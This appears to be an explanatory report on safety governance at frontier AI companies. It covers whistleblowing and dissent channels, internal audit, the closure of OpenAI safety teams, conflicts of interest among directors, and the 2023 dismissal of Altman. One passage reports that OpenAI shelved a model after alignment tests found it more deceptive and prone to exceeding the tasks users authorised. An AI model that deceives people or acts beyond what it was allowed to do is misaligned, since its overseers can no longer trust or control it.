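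When AIWI published *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports went to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, and complaints about that officer went to its president. Anthropic has since widened the choice of recipients. AIWI praised the company as the first frontier AI company to commit publicly to monitoring its own reporting system. Anthropic now also commissions a roughly annual outside review of whether it has kept its main procedural commitments, but the reviewer does not assess whether Anthropic's safety decisions were right.

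The group advises employees to see a lawyer before they report anything serious internally. It cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, showing that 95% of the people in documented retaliation cases had first reported internally. That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because about three quarters of successful whistleblowers also started internally, and an employer has to know about a complaint before it can punish anyone for it. The figures are a reason for caution, but they do not measure how likely retaliation is.

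These reviews examined what the companies had written. A better test would be how many people use the channels, how many choose to stay anonymous, and what happens to their careers afterwards. AIWI wants companies to track and publish such figures, which it says no AI company was doing in December 2025.

### An auditor who works for the board

A report is more likely to reach the directors intact if the person who receives it works for them. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) proposes a team inside each company to examine how well the company manages risk. The team would be independent of senior management and report to the board, usually through its audit committee.

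The proposal draws on the Three Lines Model, which divides responsibility for risk and is especially popular in finance. The people who build and sell a product are responsible for its risks. Specialists in areas such as security or compliance help them and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors do neither job, so they can tell the board honestly whether the other two groups are doing theirs well.

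At an AI company, engineers might test a model for dangerous abilities and safety specialists might review the results. An auditor could then check that the tests took place before the release, that nobody had left out a bad result, and that the directors had received an accurate account. Schuett also suggests that the auditors could be a contact point for whistleblowers. An employee who suspected a manager of hiding a result could report this to someone with access to the records and no stake in the release.

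Schuett cites research in other industries that associates internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. Well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors, so the association does not prove that auditors cause these benefits. Financial auditors also have established standards to check against, while AI companies are still working out what a good safety test is. Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on people who can recognise bad practices.

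An auditor is most useful when the dispute is about whether colleagues followed the rules or told the board the truth. If two researchers agree on the test results but disagree about how much risk is acceptable, the auditor can make sure the board hears both, but has no special authority on the answer.

### An ethics board as a contact point

An ethics board could let staff raise safety concerns outside the ordinary chain of command. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes a hypothetical engineer who finds a severe safety flaw and a research lead who threatens to fire them for speaking up. The engineer could take the problem to the ethics board, which would report it to the directors, preferably to a risk committee. The directors could then press management to act. The ethics board could also advise the engineer on getting legal help, or even on taking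 the matter to a government agency or the press.

The ethics board could be part of the company or a separate organisation with a contract. Either way, staff could discuss confidential material with it more easily than with a complete outsider, which matters if the material describes a flaw that criminals could exploit. Staff would have to know about the service and trust it, and at least one member of the board would need experience with whistleblowers. Schuett and colleagues think the role is promising, but warn that it is delicate and "could easily make things worse". For example, an employee might rely on the board for protection that it could not provide.

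Past ethics boards had little power over the companies that created them. Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its ethics board, and nine of the eleven members resigned. Google announced an advisory council on AI and closed it a week later, after protests about some of its members. Both cases show how easily a company can bypass or abolish an adviser, although neither body existed mainly to hear complaints from staff. An ethics board would offer more protection if it had a guaranteed right to address the company's directors, and if no one but the directors could dismiss its members.

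### Dissent channels in government

US government agencies have much longer experience of formal dissent. The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, so that diplomats could object to foreign policy without first persuading their superiors. The rules forbid reprisals against those who use it. Messages go to the department's Policy Planning Staff, who pass them to the Secretary of State and other senior officials and must normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days.

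The best-known messages are those that reached the press. Fifty-one diplomats called in 2016 for military strikes against the Syrian government, and President Obama did not change his policy. About 1,000 signed a message in 2017 against President Trump's ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries. Trump's press secretary said they should "get with the program or they can go". Twenty-three staff at the embassy in Kabul warned in July 2021 that the Afghan government could soon collapse, and urged a faster evacuation. The administration announced evacuation flights for Afghan allies the next day, but it must have been planning them already. Kabul fell a month later. A message that changed a policy would probably have stayed confidential, so these cases may make the channel look less effective than it is.

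The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US nuclear plants, treats dissent more like a scientific appeal. An employee who disagrees with an official position can file a "differing professional opinion". Managers then appoint a panel, normally of three people who had no part in the original decision, including one chosen from names the employee suggests. The panel studies the question and writes a report. A senior manager then decides and explains the decision, which the employee can appeal to a higher official.

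Michael Peck, a former chief inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the procedure in 2013. Peck argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that the equipment could withstand shaking from nearby faults. The panel and the managers disagreed with Peck, who lost an appeal in September 2014, more than a year after filing the original disagreement. The agency later released the file, so outsiders could read Peck's argument and the reasons for rejecting it.

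OpenAI's review of safety concerns resembles the Dissent Channel more than the nuclear procedure, because it brings an objection to people in authority without asking a neutral panel who is right. OpenAI's staff can remain anonymous, but they have no guarantee that their concern will reach the top or receive a reasoned answer. The nuclear procedure suits technical disputes better, and an AI company could easily adopt its panel, written reasons and right of appeal. The procedure's slowness is a harder problem, since a company may replace the disputed model several times within a year.

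Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how the US government could run a single national project to build artificial general intelligence. She recommends a dissent channel that must resolve concerns as well as record them. A representative would argue the dissenter's case and answer questions, so the dissenter could stay anonymous. She also wants technical staff to be able to trigger an emergency pause. This would deal with the delay while a concern is resolved, but it would let a few employees hold up a valuable product, and a company would have to decide how soon managers could overrule them.

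### Safety teams as a form of voice

An employee who complains alone takes a personal risk. A safety team can raise the same objection as part of its job, with a budget to gather evidence and a manager who attends the important meetings. However, the team depends on the executives it may have to criticise. Nemeth's experiments with devil's advocates also suggest that colleagues may discount objections from people whose job is to object.

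OpenAI has repeatedly created such teams and then closed them. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Both leaders resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and said it was integrating the work across its research groups. Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

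Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and had never given it the promised share of computing power. The promise covered four years, so a shortage in the first ten months did not strictly break it. Still, this is the strongest complaint about OpenAI's safety teams, because the company had named a figure and the person in charge of the work said publicly that resources were short. OpenAI could answer it by publishing how much computing power the team received.

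The AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for more powerful AI, closed in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. Rosie Campbell later described the closure in court. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready, but he did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. He wanted more independence and freedom to publish, and OpenAI said it supported his decision to leave. The closure is therefore weaker evidence of a quarrel than the end of the Superalignment team.

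OpenAI created the Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to promote its mission among staff and the public. In February 2026 it disbanded the team of six or seven people and moved them to other work, describing this as routine reorganisation in a fast-moving company. The team's leader, Josh Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist" and has since left the company.

Platformer had already described such a pattern in 2024. Executives back a safety team at first, then lose enthusiasm as commercial pressure grows. Some staff speak out, and the company breaks up the team and says its work is now everyone's responsibility.

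In the latest case, OpenAI denied an August 2026 Financial Times report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes, at the end of July. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) repeated the report. In an update to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the team still existed, with leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. TNW admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story.

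In both accounts, senior staff divide the work by subject, so the disagreement is partly over whether they are still a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness for about five months, moved to studying the implications of self-improving AI. A good argument for such a change is that a central safety office may write warnings that nobody acts on, whereas specialists who sit with the engineers can influence a model while it is being built. But specialists who work for a product team may find it harder to oppose that team's launch. Much depends on who decides their pay and promotion, and on whether Jain can stop a release when a product manager objects.

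A company can also restrict a team without closing it. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025. WIRED reported that he told colleagues in a parting message that the economic research team was drifting from real research towards advocacy for the company. WIRED's unnamed sources said that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on AI's economic harms, such as lost jobs. According to the same report, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research about them. OpenAI said that it had hired a chief economist and widened the scope of the research. A list of papers that staff proposed and managers refused would help show whether OpenAI held back such work, but outsiders can see only the published papers.

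The team closures show that OpenAI often reorganises its safety work, which must make it harder for a team to build up authority. This does not prove that OpenAI now spends less on safety, because it could have moved the same people and computers elsewhere. Former employees know more about this than outsiders, but the disappointed ones are more likely to speak publicly.

### When a company holds back a model

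OpenAI has also shelved a model because of its own safety tests. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Jain said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

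Two months after the disputed reorganisation, OpenAI lost a flagship product because of its own safety tests, at a time of intense competition. According to TNW, the company had also slowed another model in early August because of its hacking abilities. These decisions count against the simplest version of the critics' account, that OpenAI broke up its safety teams and left nobody who could stop a launch.

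It is less clear that the decision was a victory for dissenting staff. Jain and the executives may have agreed as soon as they saw the results. A deceptive model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so there may have been commercial as well as safety reasons for the decision. A procedure faces a harder test when only the safety staff want to stop a model that customers would like.

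In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, delayed a frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its protections and said the delay could be extended if progress was unsatisfactory by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The announcement shows that Amodei was willing to wait, but it leaves the same uncertainty about what would have happened if a junior researcher had wanted the delay and he had not.

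To judge that, an outsider would need to know how often staff asked for a delay, how often managers refused, and how many refusals reached the directors. Zico Kolter's testimony about the safety committee's two requests for a delay gives a small part of this information, but it leaves out any staff requests that managers refused before the directors heard of them.

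## Conflict-of-interest rules for directors, staff and funders

Reporting a safety concern to the board does little good if the directors who receive it stand to gain by ignoring it. Conflicts of interest are common in AI, where the same people often found companies, invest in others and advise the charities and agencies that study them. A conflict can arise from shares, a second job or a marriage, and having one is not in itself misconduct.

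### Four remedies

Disclosure is the mildest conflict-of-interest rule. When someone discloses a tie, colleagues or the public can treat that person's advice with more caution. But the person can still join the discussion and vote, and the rule depends on them to speak up. Disclosure rules can also miss important ties. Meyer (2023), in *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards*, notes that listed US companies must tell shareholders about significant transactions with a director's other firm, but need not mention that the other firm is a competitor.

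Recusal keeps a person with a conflict of interest out of a particular discussion or vote. Douglas Chia, a governance specialist at Rutgers Law School, told Meyer that boards usually let a director keep both roles and leave the room when the conflict comes up. This works well if the conflict arises once a year, but badly if it touches most of the agenda. The director also still learns confidential information that could help the other company.

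Divestment means selling the shares or other interest. It removes the financial motive and lets the organisation keep the person. However, shares in a private company can be hard to sell, a sale after the decision comes too late, and divestment does not resolve conflicts that arise from family ties.

Resigning from one of the two roles is the strongest remedy. It ends the person's power over future decisions in that role, but it cannot undo earlier decisions, and the person keeps the information they learned. The organisation they leave also loses their knowledge.

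### OpenAI's 2019 rule

When OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary, it allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold a financial stake in the subsidiary at any one time (OpenAI, 2019). Directors with a stake had to recuse themselves from votes where the interests of investors and employees might conflict with the nonprofit's mission, including any vote on paying those groups.

OpenAI had nine directors at the start of 2023, so a minority could be at most four. If four directors held stakes, they could not vote on whether to let investors keep more of the profits. Three of the other five could carry the proposal if a simple majority was enough. If one of those five also stepped aside because of another conflict of interest, the remaining four could split evenly.

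All nine directors could vote on an ordinary question, such as where to rent an office, and the four with stakes would need only one more vote for a majority. The rule's effect therefore depended largely on who decided which questions were ordinary, which the announcement did not specify. Read literally, the rule covered many safety decisions, because delaying a lucrative model costs investors money.

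The rule also applied only to stakes in OpenAI itself, so a director could own part of a rival, supplier or customer and still vote. It did not say whether indirect stakes counted, such as the investment by director Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, one of the subsidiary's first investors. Altman took no shares, and told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo challenged him for not mentioning an indirect interest through another company, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Fortune (2023) reported that by November 2023 no director could have a financial interest in OpenAI, which would be stricter than the 2019 rule and would make the definition of an interest even more important.

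### Directors with ties to rivals

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended giving OpenAI $30 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). As part of the grant, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he would help oversee the safety work. At the time, Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario and with Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers who also advised Open Philanthropy.

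The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, and Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest. His resignation resolved the issue for OpenAI, but the family tie remained a concern in his policy work. In the discussion under *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, the 2024 announcement of his move to the think tank, a commenter asked whether he would try to sell the couple's AI shares. Karnofsky replied that his wife did not currently plan to sell all of hers. He has said elsewhere that she made a non-binding pledge to give 80% of her Anthropic shares to charity, and that he regularly discloses the tie at the start of meetings. He also believes that the policies he supports would, if anything, reduce the shares' value. This is a reasonable response to concerns about financial gain, but he might still be lenient towards his wife's company for other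 reasons.

Three more directors left OpenAI's board in 2023, including Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, in March. His venture capital firm, Greylock, was backing companies that paid for OpenAI's tools, and he had co-founded Inflection AI, which was developing similar technology. He said that leaving would settle in advance any future problems for OpenAI and Greylock's companies, and that the board had been careful to avoid conflicts until then (Malay Mail, 2023). He also asked whether his seat might "potentially look like" it was giving some companies an economic advantage (NECN).

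Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board* (2023) gives a different account. Its unnamed sources said that Altman had insisted that Hoffman leave, and that Hoffman had played down his role in Inflection. Hoffman declined to comment and Altman did not respond. The conflict is the same in both accounts, but if Semafor's sources are right, Altman used it as chief executive to remove a director who supervised him. A board can avoid that suspicion by having its independent directors decide which directors must leave.

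Shivon Zilis, a technology executive who had worked at three of Musk's companies, sat on OpenAI's board from 2020. She and Musk had twins in 2021 and agreed to keep his paternity confidential. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*, she disclosed it to Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, in July 2022, after a news outlet warned her it was about to publish the story. The board considered the matter and let her stay. She testified that she did not discuss her OpenAI work with Musk while she was a director. But before she joined the board, she had asked Musk whether she should stay close to OpenAI's founders "to keep information flowing", and he had said yes.

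Musk was not yet running a direct rival when the board made its decision, but in 2023 he began building one, xAI, and Zilis left. Hinchliffe (2026), in *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood*, quotes her text to a friend that once the father of her children was competing with OpenAI and would recruit its staff, "there is nothing to be done". When asked in court about divided loyalties, Zilis said her allegiance was to the best outcome for humanity from AI. That is close to OpenAI's own mission, but it does not resolve the concern, because someone can sincerely want the best for humanity and think a rival is more likely to achieve it.

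Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, joined OpenAI's board in 2021, when the company said it needed expertise in public policy (OpenAI, 2021). He announced in late June 2023 that he was running for president and had left the board by mid-July, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loses Director With Exit of Republican Hopeful Hurd* (2023). His conflict was more political than financial, because a presidential candidate has to take positions on how the government should treat companies like OpenAI.

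Adam D'Angelo stayed on OpenAI's board while running Quora, whose product Poe gives users access to chatbots from several companies, including OpenAI. Quora was OpenAI's customer but competed with ChatGPT for users. Altman defended him in November 2023, writing that D'Angelo had always been clear about the potential conflict, had recused himself when appropriate and had offered to leave if the board ever thought it necessary. Altman had little reason to flatter D'Angelo, who had taken part in dismissing him days earlier, although the two did have to work together again. OpenAI still lists D'Angelo as an independent director.

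Hoffman and D'Angelo both had companies that offered chatbots, but only Hoffman left, so it is hard to see a consistent standard. One possible justification is that Inflection was training its own large models, while Poe mostly resold access to other companies' models. OpenAI could have clarified the distinction by publishing a rule about competing businesses, like the one it had for shares.

### Altman's investments

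The trial of Musk's lawsuit produced the most detailed evidence about an AI executive's outside interests. Molo showed the court a list of Altman's stakes in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. They were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026). The largest were $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, which is trying to build a fusion power plant, $633 million in the payments company Stripe, and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing. The size of a stake matters in judging a conflict of interest. OpenAI has a $10 billion computing deal with the chipmaker Cerebras, but Altman's stake in Cerebras was worth $3.2 million, a tiny part of his wealth.

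Helion is the hardest case for recusal. Altman owned about a third of the company and chaired its board. He testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's directors to explore working with Helion and vouched for the deal. In 2024 Helion signed an agreement that could supply OpenAI with power in future. Altman said he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign. GeekWire reported that when Molo asked what the recusal had covered, Altman answered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". Helion also said he had recused himself, and that he left its board in March 2026 so the two companies could explore further partnerships.

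On this account, Altman put the Helion proposal on the agenda and recommended it, but did not vote on it. Zilis testified that Brockman, who also had a stake, did not vote either, and that both men told the board about their interests. She still found the proposal "super out of left field", since Helion had not shown that its technology worked at scale. Directors who depend on the chief executive for information, and know which result he wants, may find it hard to judge such a proposal independently even when he recuses himself.

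In Altman's defence, OpenAI needs enormous amounts of electricity, and he testified that he spent "a huge percentage" of his time securing energy and computing power. It would also be odd for him to hide a promising supplier because he owned part of it. OpenAI had not bought any power from Helion when he testified, so it had not overpaid. But Helion had no revenue and a private valuation of $5.4 billion, and a famous future customer can raise such a company's value long before it delivers anything. The House Oversight Committee raised this possibility when it asked Altman for documents in May 2026.

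The 2019 rule would not have covered this conflict of interest. A chief executive who owns no shares in OpenAI but a third of a supplier may gain more when OpenAI agrees to terms that favour the supplier than when it negotiates better terms for itself. Under a stricter form of recusal, another executive would propose and negotiate the deal, and the directors would receive independent advice on it.

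Altman went further in the $200 million data deal with Reddit in May 2024 by taking part in the negotiations. His Reddit shares had been worth more than $600 million when the company went public that year, and Molo said he had an "obvious conflict" in leading the talks. Altman replied that the talks began as mediation under a threat of legal action, that the board had asked him to take part because he knew the most about the matter, and that others were in the room. He said the board would approve the final terms and called the arrangement "standard corporate recusal". It is looser than the practice Chia described, in which the person with the conflict leaves the room. Altman had sold his Reddit stake by the end of 2025, which removed the conflict only for later deals.

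### Funders and the people they pay

Funders can have conflicts too, and can create them for the groups they support. In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. In December, OpenAI announced a record score for its new model o3. The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 questions. OpenAI could see the questions and their solutions, apart from 50 that Epoch kept back as a check.

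A company that can read the answers to a test could train its model on them, and the model's score would mean little. Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems, and OpenAI said it had not used them to guide the development of o3. Nobody has shown otherwise. But the set of 50 questions was not yet complete when OpenAI announced the score, and Epoch's project lead said Epoch could not vouch for the result until it had tested the model on them. Critics also complained that contributors had not known who was paying and so had no chance to refuse.

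Earlier disclosure would have dealt with that complaint, but it would not have made the score more trustworthy. The set of 50 does make it more trustworthy because, like a recusal, it keeps the interested party away from the deciding part of the test.

Epoch AI admits that its late disclosure was a mistake and that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI's models. It promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks, give AI companies access on equal terms and disclose such arrangements from the start. Its list of funders and clients now shows that OpenAI paid for a FrontierMath data audit and a further project in 2026, and that Epoch has also worked for Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Having several competing clients makes Epoch less dependent on any one of them, though it could still be reluctant to annoy the industry as a whole. Epoch also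 invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, so that it will have more money if AI advances quickly and its work matters more. It discloses these investments, but because it also forecasts AI progress, they give it a modest financial interest in optimistic forecasts.

Open Philanthropy asks employees who investigate grants to list family members, partners, close friends, former employers and others whose interests overlap with their work, and to update the list at least once a year. Its lawyers identify the serious conflicts, and the employees involved must take set steps. But Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such relationships in August 2017, five months after the OpenAI grant. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that some disclosures had intruded unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees, and that decision-makers still consider relationships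 before they approve a grant. Privacy is a good reason not to publish a list of people's friends and partners, but outsiders can no longer check how a funder handled a case like Karnofsky's.

### A chair who joined Anthropic

On 2 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Matt Clifford would run its relations with governments outside North America. Clifford was the founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious science, including AI, and had written the government's plan for AI. He intended to remain ARIA's chair while working for Anthropic, which made the case a public test of recusal as a way to manage conflicts of interest.

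Officials had known of the plan since 31 July and agreed safeguards in August, according to a letter from the science minister (McDonald, 2026). Under these safeguards, Clifford would recuse himself from decisions that could benefit Anthropic and would not use what he learned at ARIA to the company's advantage. Two days after the announcement, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister objecting to a "clear conflict of interest" (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal to resolve.

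Clifford decided to resign on 6 September and announced it the next day. He said he did not want his new job to become "a distraction" from ARIA's work, Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reported. Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, notes that the Guardian said senior MPs had forced him out, whereas he presented the decision as his own.

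Clifford agreed to stay until 6 November, under tighter terms, while the government looked for a successor. Until then, ARIA could not form partnerships with Anthropic. Clifford had to stay out of any decision that might favour the company disproportionately, even indirectly, and ARIA had to report every fortnight on how it was applying the safeguards. McDonald expressed confidence in these terms but also ordered a review of how his department handles conflicts of interest. He did not specify in his letter what kind of conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal.

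The original safeguards lasted only five days after the announcement, so nobody can say whether they would have prevented favouritism. No one produced evidence that Clifford had misused his position. But the safeguards did not persuade Parliament, which matters a good deal for a body that spends taxpayers' money. They would also have been awkward to apply because much of ARIA's research involves AI. Somebody would have had to decide, for each grant, whether Anthropic might benefit, and the chair would have missed many of the discussions he was meant to lead.

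### The cost of strict rules

Some governance experts would make directors choose between a board seat and a competing business. "You cannot compete with the company on whose board you sit," Charles Elson of the University of Delaware told Meyer. Nell Minow, who advises investors, doubted that recusal could handle conflicts over AI, because AI now affects every part of a technology company's strategy. But David Berger, a Silicon Valley lawyer, said companies often choose directors because they know the industry so well. A company must decide whether that knowledge is worth the risk, and whether it trusts the director not to misuse what they learn.

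Choosing between independence and expertise is especially difficult in AI because experienced people tend to have several ties to organisations in the field. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. A rule that excluded everyone with a similar history would disqualify many of the people able to question a safety test. Directors from outside the field would have fewer conflicts but would depend more on what executives told them.

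Strict rules can also leave a board short of voting members. The three departures in 2023 reduced OpenAI's board from nine directors to six. With Altman and Brockman recused from a proposal like Helion's, only four could vote. One more recusal would have left three, so two people could have decided for the whole organisation. OpenAI's present board of eleven would still have seven voting members after four recusals.

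Semafor argued that a start-up can be better off with a board that appears to have a conflict of interest than with an inexperienced one. It suggested that Hoffman might have had the stature to stop Altman's dismissal that November. Whether his departure from the board did harm therefore depends partly on whether the dismissal was right. Semafor also assumed that Hoffman had little to gain from Inflection because he was already rich, but a founder can want a company to succeed for reasons other than money.

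Recusal works better when the conflict concerns an occasional contract and the board has enough other members to judge it. When a director helps run a direct rival, or a chair's other employer has an interest in much of the agenda, resignation is safer. A board can reduce the damage from a resignation by finding a successor before the director leaves. OpenAI did not manage this in 2023, and according to Semafor's sources, Altman had been trying for months to add directors when the remaining board dismissed him.

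## The OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive in November 2023

On Thursday 16 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors signed a document that ended Sam Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. The signatories were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and the three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University. Within a week Altman was back, and only D'Angelo of the four remained on the board. Most of the detailed evidence about that week is sworn testimony from Musk's lawsuit. The lawyers on each side chose questions that helped their own case, and the witnesses still disagree on important points.

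### Four votes out of six

In a sworn deposition in October 2025, before the trial, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for "at least a year" (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He would not call this planning because it had not seemed feasible. He had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman.

While the board had nine members, a majority needed five votes. Sutskever and the three independent directors had only four, and would have had to win over Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis or Will Hurd. Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd had all left by mid-July, for reasons of their own. A majority of the remaining six was four, so the same four people could now dismiss Altman on their own.

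If any of the four directors who voted to remove Altman had refused, the six-member board could have split three to three and he would have kept his job. Altman could also have blocked them by adding two allies to the board, which would have made the vote four against four. One ally would not have been enough, since four is still a majority of seven. Semafor's sources said he had been trying for months to add directors, so his opponents had a reason to act before he succeeded.

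### A memo built on screenshots

After Sutskever talked to the independent directors about Altman, they asked him for supporting evidence. He thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo, who asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo, accusing Altman on the first page of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo only to the three independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He also sent the board a similar memo about Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

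Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever told the jury he had collected evidence for about a year. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that she had already complained to Altman directly. In a document from September 2022, Murati wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people was creating chaos, and asked Altman to bring his worries to her so she would not hear of them from others. Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time".

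OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked Sutskever how much of the memo he had checked. Sutskever had written that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman once ran, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was repeating a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he had not asked Lightcap about it. Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, has publicly denied that it fired Altman. Sutskever had also written that Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman. He had heard this from Murati too, and had not asked Brockman about it.

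In the memo, Sutskever suggested that the directors talk to two colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he did not know whether anyone had. He named Peter Welinder as a witness to one episode and placed Diane Yoon at meetings between Murati and Altman, but he had not spoken to Yoon and knew of no director who had spoken to Welinder. When Eddy asked why he had not approached the people he named, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He had fully believed Murati, and he told Eddy that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

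Second-hand information can be true, and a screenshot at least preserves what somebody wrote. Sutskever also had direct knowledge of one episode, in which he said Altman had told him and a fellow researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. But that quarrel was about Sutskever's own position. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, saw the whole affair in those terms. In an email that weekend, published in *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026), he told colleagues that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman. The directors needed to hear from people with less at stake before they could separate evidence from grievance in the memo.

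When he testified, Sutskever held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. He therefore had little to gain by damaging its chief executive, which gives some reason to trust his criticisms of Altman. The same interests call for more caution about his criticisms of the former directors, which helped OpenAI's defence.

### The safety review of GPT-4 Turbo

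One section of the memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether a new model needed a safety review. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, relying on The New Yorker. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided the model did not have to go to the Deployment Safety Board, an internal group that reviewed models before release. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Murati answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth.

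She had checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer, whose account did not match Altman's. According to AI Directory, she made sure the model went through the review anyway. Her testimony therefore supports only half of the charge that Molo put to Schizer. She said Altman had misdescribed the rules, but not that he had released the model without a review.

Sutskever did not know whether the model had gone to the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had thought at the time that he knew, but later said, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it." He had never asked Kwon. A short conversation with Kwon might have told the directors whether Altman had deliberately lied to get round a safety check or there had been a misunderstanding between him and his lawyer, which would be much less serious.

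Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that in a separate incident Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had assessed it. She did not think that model was very dangerous, but wanted OpenAI to set strong precedents before its models became more powerful. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, the Indian release was one of the warning signs that led the board to act.

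### What the directors said, and Altman's denial

Toner told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the decision was about trust and not about AI safety, as Fortune (2023) reported. Murati also testified that her complaints were "completely management related". Many people had assumed at the time that the directors acted out of fear of the technology, and The Information reported that employees had been arguing about whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough.

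*Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes a fuller account that Toner gave in May 2024. She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied outright. By her account, he always had an innocent-sounding explanation, so no single incident seemed serious enough to act on, but eventually all four directors concluded that they could not believe what he told them. Her best-known example was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which she said the board learned about on Twitter. The Daily Journal reported that she repeated under oath that directors had heard of it through social media. The former directors also said Altman had not told the board that he owned a fund OpenAI had set up to invest in start-ups.

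McCauley described three sets of concerns to the court: Altman's resistance to oversight, his lies, and complaints from senior staff. She said his behaviour had caused "repeated crisis events" and that people in the company had begun to copy his dishonesty. She also said the loss of trust had undermined the board's main way of overseeing the company.

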